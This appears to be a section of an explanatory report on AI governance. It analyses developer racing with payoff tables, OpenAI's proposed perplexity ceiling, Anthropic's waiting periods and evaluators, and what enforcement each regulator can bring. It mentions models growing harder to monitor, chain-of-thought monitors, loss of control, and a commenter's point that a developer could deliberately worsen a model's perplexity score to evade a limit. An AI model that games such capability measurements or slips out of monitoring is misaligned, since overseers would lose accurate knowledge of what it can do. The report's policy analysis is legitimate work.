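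Supporters of a ban have a good reply to part of this. A world without superintelligence would still have AI, so V₀ should include what AlphaFold, today's frontier models and their narrower successors can do for medicine. If weaker AI would raise average remaining life from 40 years to 55, and superintelligence would raise it to 60, the highest acceptable risk would fall from 33% to 8%. Bostrom doubts that weaker systems would cut death rates quickly, because new treatments need long trials and then must reach patients around the world. Cures from a superintelligence might face some of the same delays, in which case his estimate of the harm of waiting is too high.

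### Guesses and consent

All three positions rely on probabilities that nobody can check. Averaging the guesses is better than ignoring them, but it leaves out what people could gain by finding out more. Suppose half of the experts put the risk at 1% and half at 50%, and success would raise remaining life from 40 years to 60. The average risk is 25.5%, below the limit of 33%, so an immediate launch looks worthwhile, giving 44.7 years of life on average. But if researchers could first discover which group was right, and people launched only if the risk was 1%, the average would be 49.7 years. The research would be worth up to five years of life for every person alive, minus any years lost to the delay.

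Even with better estimates, we would still have to decide who may take the risk. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, but a surgeon needs the patient's consent. A few companies and governments would be deciding for 8 billion people whose interests differ. For example, if a launch carried a 40% risk of death and gave survivors 20 extra years, a person with 10 years left could expect to live 18 more years, while a person with 60 years left could expect only 48.

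The public seems unwilling to take the risk. A reader's comment under plex (2025), *Statement on Superintelligence*, quotes a survey in which 64% of people said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe, and only 5% supported fast, unregulated development. Survey answers depend on how the question is worded, and few respondents will have considered the cures they might miss if development is delayed.

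Refusing to build superintelligence also imposes a choice on people who did not agree to it, such as a dying patient who would accept the risk. But a refusal can be reversed the next year, although some people will have died by then, whereas a disastrous launch cannot be undone. This difference favours waiting when the estimates are poor and likely to improve, and it gives the Statement's demand for public support a firmer basis than its demand for scientific consensus. The Statement does not specify who would measure that support, or whether the people of one country could give it on behalf of everyone else.

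## Can limits hold when developers compete?

The rules for when to launch a superintelligence assume that one planner decides for everyone. In practice, several companies decide separately, and a company that waits alone may just lose its lead to a rival.

### Two developers

Suppose two companies share a market worth $100 billion. Each can be careful, which means working more slowly and testing more, or it can race. If both make the same choice, they split the market equally. If only one races, it takes $80 billion and leaves $20 billion. Racing also raises the chance of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. That chance is 2% if both are careful, 11% if one races and 20% if both do. These are one company's average results, in billions of dollars:

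| The company's choice | Rival is careful | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Be careful | 49 | 17.8 |
| Race | 71.2 | 40 |

Each company would rather they both took care (49 each) than both raced (40 each). But each earns $22.2 billion more by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race. Promising to take care doesn't help, because each company gains by breaking the promise. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

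The result changes if racing is more dangerous. Suppose a single racer is enough to raise the chance of disaster to 50%. Racing against a careful rival now earns only 40, so a company will be careful if it knows its rival will be. Against a racing rival, racing is still better, earning 25 compared with 10 for care. Care is the better choice if the company thinks its rival is more than 62.5% likely to be careful.

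In the first case, the companies need someone who can punish any company that races, while in the second they need only reliable information about each other. OpenAI describes the second problem when it complains of making major safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards.

### A ceiling on capability

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed two principles on 30 November 2026. The first is to limit how far superintelligence may exceed people, and to raise that limit as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. The second is that developers should show they have sufficient safeguards before they pass each capability threshold. OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on how well models can be monitored, because its own models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable.

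A limit defined relative to people needs a fixed idea of what people can do. If that includes what they can do with AI tools, each new model raises the limit on the next one.

The company's proposed yardstick comes from its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token of a text it has not seen. Suppose the text continues with four tokens, and a model had given them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Multiplied together, these come to 1/64. The perplexity is the fourth root of 64, or 2.83, which means that the model was on average as unsure as somebody choosing among 2.83 equally likely tokens. A better model that gave each token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. Researchers usually quote the natural logarithm, which is also the average of −ln p over all the tokens:

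log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

The two models score 1.04 and 0.69. OpenAI's published scores, listed in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, fall between those figures.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What OpenAI observed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.5 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| About 0.76 | 2.1 | Answers to long-standing mathematical questions |
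| 0.68 to 0.7 (not yet reached) | About 2.0 | Unknown |

Pachocki expects new abilities in the last row but doesn't know what they will be, and says OpenAI may not be testing for them. He thinks AI could help produce a rush of basic advances in training "as soon as 2027", and that monitoring is unlikely to improve fast enough to keep up. He therefore wants developers to agree on a limit and not cross it until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for misbehaviour in the reasoning a model writes down.

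A ceiling at 0.7 would let people keep all the capabilities of today's models, including mathematics, and would mainly guard against loss of control. It would also slow recursive self-improvement, because better models help researchers find ways to lower the score further.

Pachocki admits that perplexity has several weaknesses as a common measure:

- Laboratories train and test on different data, so their scores are hard to compare. OpenAI's test text is its own computer code, which is a poor guide to the general ability of older models.
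- The score doesn't correspond directly to any task people care about.
- It misses improvements made after the first stage of training, such as teaching a model to reason step by step.
- Nobody knows the lowest possible score, because some text is unpredictable.

Not knowing the lowest possible score would make a threshold hard to set. If the lowest possible score were 0.6, going from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of the reducible error, but if it were 0.4, the same step would remove only 22%.

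The third is the most serious because it has already happened. thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* notes that OpenAI's graph shows little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Nearly all the progress between them came from later stages of training, so a perplexity ceiling would hardly have affected it. Pachocki would combine perplexity with other measurements, and in such a period the limit would have to rely mostly on those.

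Even the comparison between laboratories needs an adjustment. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word, which lowers their score per token. Suppose two equally good models predict a passage of 600 bytes. One divides it into 130 tokens and scores 0.8 per token, while the other divides it into 200 and scores 0.52, for the same total uncertainty. Per byte, both score 0.25 bits. OpenAI employees replied that they had not made a specific proposal and that the adjustment would be easy. Microsoft has already published a directly comparable score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, using OpenAI's test text and the same way of dividing it into tokens.

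Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, objected that a developer could cheat by making its model predict some text worse on purpose while hardly reducing the abilities it cares about. Davidmanheim thinks most other measures would be easier to cheat on. Stein-Perlman also objected that companies would keep discovering better training methods while they waited at the limit, and could then advance suddenly when it was raised.

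*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) notes that Altman and Brockman also do not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that crossed it. They leave society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed people. *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (International Business Times, 2026) adds that Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI unit would have to accept the same measurements and restrictions.

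### Five principles and a waiting period

Dario Amodei published his plan on the same day that Altman and Brockman published theirs. His is an outline for American legislation that would give someone veto power. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) gives the fullest account of its five principles.

1. Companies assess the risks of training and using models internally as well as of releasing them.
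2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders carry out mandatory tests.
3. Evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's.
4. A more capable new model may not help to improve future models for 60 to 90 days.
5. The pace of development depends on progress in safeguards, and the government can block the training or use of a model that gets too far ahead of them.

Amodei would keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they followed the new rules. Individual states could also pass stricter laws.

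He considers two methods for the fifth principle. One limits the computing power companies may use for AI research. The other blocks new models until safeguards catch up, and he prefers it because it rewards companies for developing safeguards. Johnson (2026) writes in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, could decide when a pause is needed.

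The waiting period is meant to stop AI research from speeding itself up without limit. Suppose the first new model takes 120 days to build, and each model halves the time needed to build the next. The build times of 120, 60, 30 days and so on never add up to more than 240 days, however many models there are. The table shows the time until the last model could start work on its successor, assuming no work on the next model happens during the waits.

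| Models built | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 210 days | 252 | 390 | 480 |
| 6 | 236 days | 320 | 596 | 776 |
| 10 | 240 days | 380 | 840 | 1,140 |

Without a wait, the last four models arrive within four days. A 90-day wait would give researchers at least three months to study each one.

But Amodei's rule restricts only the new model. The previous model could build the next one during the wait, so the delays would be shorter than those in the table. In this example, the fourth model could build the fifth in 7.5 days and the third could build it in 15, so barring the fourth for 60 days would delay that step by only about a week. The developer could even build several models while waiting. The rule would therefore have to be combined with the fifth principle, which can block the training itself, or with a limit on computing power. Stein-Perlman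 prefers computing limits to waiting periods, but prefers waiting periods to any limit on what a model can do.

### What companies have given up

Some developers have already slowed down voluntarily. OpenAI says its 11-day halt to training after the September breach came at "a real competitive cost". The halt shows that OpenAI will stop after something goes wrong, but not whether it would stop as a precaution.

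Anthropic delayed the start of training for its own next model from November to January to protect the model better against theft and improve its alignment. It says no incident prompted the delay. InfoCom reports that dozens of technical staff moved to safety and security work and that more than 100 will follow. The company used the time to find and fix over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times. It has also begun its 14-day wait, from which safety research is exempt, and will extend the training delay if it is not satisfied by January.

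Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial", since leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). If Anthropic were three months ahead, the delay would use up almost half its lead. The company's shares were up about 8% early that day, so investors did not seem alarmed, though one morning's trading is weak evidence.

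Anthropic has also become less willing to promise restraint. In February 2026 it dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The two-company example explains why a company might want that condition, but if leaders are rarely more than a few months ahead, it will rarely be met. Anthropic's November delay went further than its policy required, and the company could end it just as freely. According to thezvi, its share prospectus says that Amodei's call for slower progress "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

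Other companies have not followed. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, and says the last, Gemini 4 Neon, leads one ranking of coding agents. The release dates don't prove that Google was careless, because they don't show how long it tested the models. But in September one of its managers, Logan Kilpatrick, said the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement", the process Amodei wants to slow.

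Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied in September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat. He said Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns. He suggests that nobody needs a common rule if each company acts on its own concerns. That works for faults that drive customers away, but much less well for a disaster that would hurt everyone, because the company that prevents it takes all the losses from the delay and gets only a small part of the benefit.

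### Who could stop a developer that refuses?

In the first version of the two-company example, racing pays $22.2 billion more than care, so a punishment has to cost a racer more than that on average to deter racing. If regulators caught only half of the racers, the penalty would have to exceed $44.4 billion, far more than any existing measure would impose.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is voluntary and has no penalty for companies that break it. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump on 29 September. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei welcomed it but warned that the public would be in danger if even one company broke its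 promises. If each of the six companies were 90% likely to keep its word, independently of the others, the chance that all six would do so would be 53%.

The accord has helped bring in outside evaluators. OpenAI says its agreements with four organisations support its commitments under the accord, ITPro reports. Depending on the project, the evaluators can see source code, training data, monitoring systems and unfinished models, and can talk to the researchers responsible. METR is assessing alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning. Goodfire is analysing models while they train, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Anthropic's evaluators include METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

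Evaluators can tell the public and rival companies whether a developer keeps its promises, which might be enough in the second version of the example. But they can't stop a developer. They also see less than "employee-like access" suggests. OpenAI's evaluators can't read internal messages, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR found most useful. thezvi, who praised the original commitment, thinks the companies' wish to protect their trade secrets has weakened it.

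State laws carry penalties, but so far they mainly require disclosure. California's SB 53 makes large developers publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar. Anthropic says in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that it supported laws like these but that transparency alone is no longer enough. California has also sued OpenAI over the summer's incidents. A court could order the company to change its conduct, but lawsuits usually take years.

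The European Union has the strongest ordinary powers. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can demand information and evaluate the most capable models. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine a model's developer up to 3% of worldwide revenue, or order the developer to restrict or withdraw the model. For the racer in the example, which sells $80 billion a year, the largest fine would be $2.4 billion. If a quarter of its sales were in Europe, losing them to a withdrawal order would cost it nearly $18 billion after allowing for the chance of disaster, which is most of what it gained by racing. But these powers mainly concern models that companies offer in Europe, so a developer could keep training elsewhere and use the result only among its own staff.

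In June, the American government showed that it can act quickly when its export controls led Anthropic to suspend two models worldwide. Those controls restricted who could use the models but did not stop anyone from training them. Officials designed them to protect national security, without a published safety standard for developers to meet.

| Measure | What it can do to a developer that refuses |
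|---|---|
| White House accord | Nothing, beyond embarrassment |
| Outside evaluators | Publish what they find, within agreed limits |
| State disclosure laws | Impose fines that are small for a large company |
| EU AI Act | Remove the model from the European market |
| US export controls | Restrict who may use the model |
| Amodei's proposed law | Block training or use |

Only the last of these would reliably stop a training run, and it does not exist yet. Johnson reports that the Democrats, who won control of the House in November, have called AI regulation a top priority. To pass a law, they would still need the Senate and either Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. Trump has warned that strict rules could slow American progress.

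### Whose rules?

Amodei has a commercial interest in the rules he proposes. Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's September plan would give Anthropic an advantage by requiring other companies to do what it already does. Karpf accepts that Amodei is sincere but notes that he was not worried enough to delay selling shares to the public. When Anthropic first called for the option of a slowdown, in June, Mint's *How artificial intelligence got better at building itself* asked what market leader would not want its competitors to stop catching up. Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down* reports that the critic Gary Marcus called the appeal "cost-free" rhetoric. The training delay in November partly answers Marcus, since the company lost time.

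Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are there because governments require them and can impose heavy fines. He asks who would pay the AI evaluators, and argues that if they earned a fifth of what the company's employees did for similar work, they would eventually apply for jobs there. He expects the arrangement to resemble the one between Enron and its accounting firm, Arthur Andersen, which approved Enron's books until the company collapsed.

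By November Amodei had moved some way towards this position. He wants the law to require evaluators, and he wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. Such a law would not settle who pays the evaluators. A public fund, perhaps financed by a levy on all developers, would remove the most obvious conflict of interest.

thezvi supports most of the plan but thinks it lacks teeth. Companies could write risk reports that satisfy an auditor without describing the real danger. He points out that Anthropic itself wrote one safety framework to comply with California's law and keeps another for its own use. He also asks how Amodei would know if safe development had become impossible. Amodei says Anthropic would stop in that case, but has not explained what would convince him.

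Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go much further and have proposed a bill to ban superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. A ban would be simpler to state than a speed limit, but officials would still have to decide which models it covered. Like Pachocki, they would have trouble measuring a model's ability before anyone knew what it could do.

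The opposite worry is that regulators would have too much power. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, said that Amodei wrote pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. He also expects the largest companies to shape the rules because they can afford the most lawyers. Rules that covered only the most capable models would spare small companies the cost of compliance, but large companies could still influence the regulator. Publishing the criteria for each decision and letting courts review it would limit abuse of the regulator's power but would also slow decisions down.

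### Rivals abroad

American law would not bind a Chinese developer. Amodei puts American companies at most six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, so two to four 90-day waits could erase that lead if each delayed American progress by the full 90 days and Chinese developers did not slow down. Trump has cited the danger of China catching up to argue for lighter rules.

Amodei would lengthen the lead instead. He wants Congress to block shipments of chips and chip-making equipment to China and cut off Chinese access to data centres elsewhere. He also wants better protection against the theft of models and the copying of their abilities through distillation. thezvi thinks the lead is already larger than Amodei says, and doubts that Chinese companies would push the frontier far if American ones paused. That doubt would make sense if Chinese companies depend heavily on copying the leaders, but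 they also do original research, and a long pause would give them more reason to rely on it.

After a September summit with China, the American government announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The channel can reassure each side that the other has noticed a danger and is responding to it. It can't be used to verify a limit on training, and neither government has agreed to such a limit.

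Export controls may also make an agreement harder to reach. China has little reason to accept a common speed limit while the United States tries to keep it behind, and an American government that gave up the controls would lose some of the lead that lets it slow down without falling behind. Each country would also need a way to check the other's data centres, which hold some of their most valuable commercial and military secrets. A country that feared disaster more than defeat could still slow down first. In the second version of the two-company example, slowing down would be the right choice for a country more than 62.5% sure its rival would do the same, but a dialogue announced only in September could hardly justify that much confidence.
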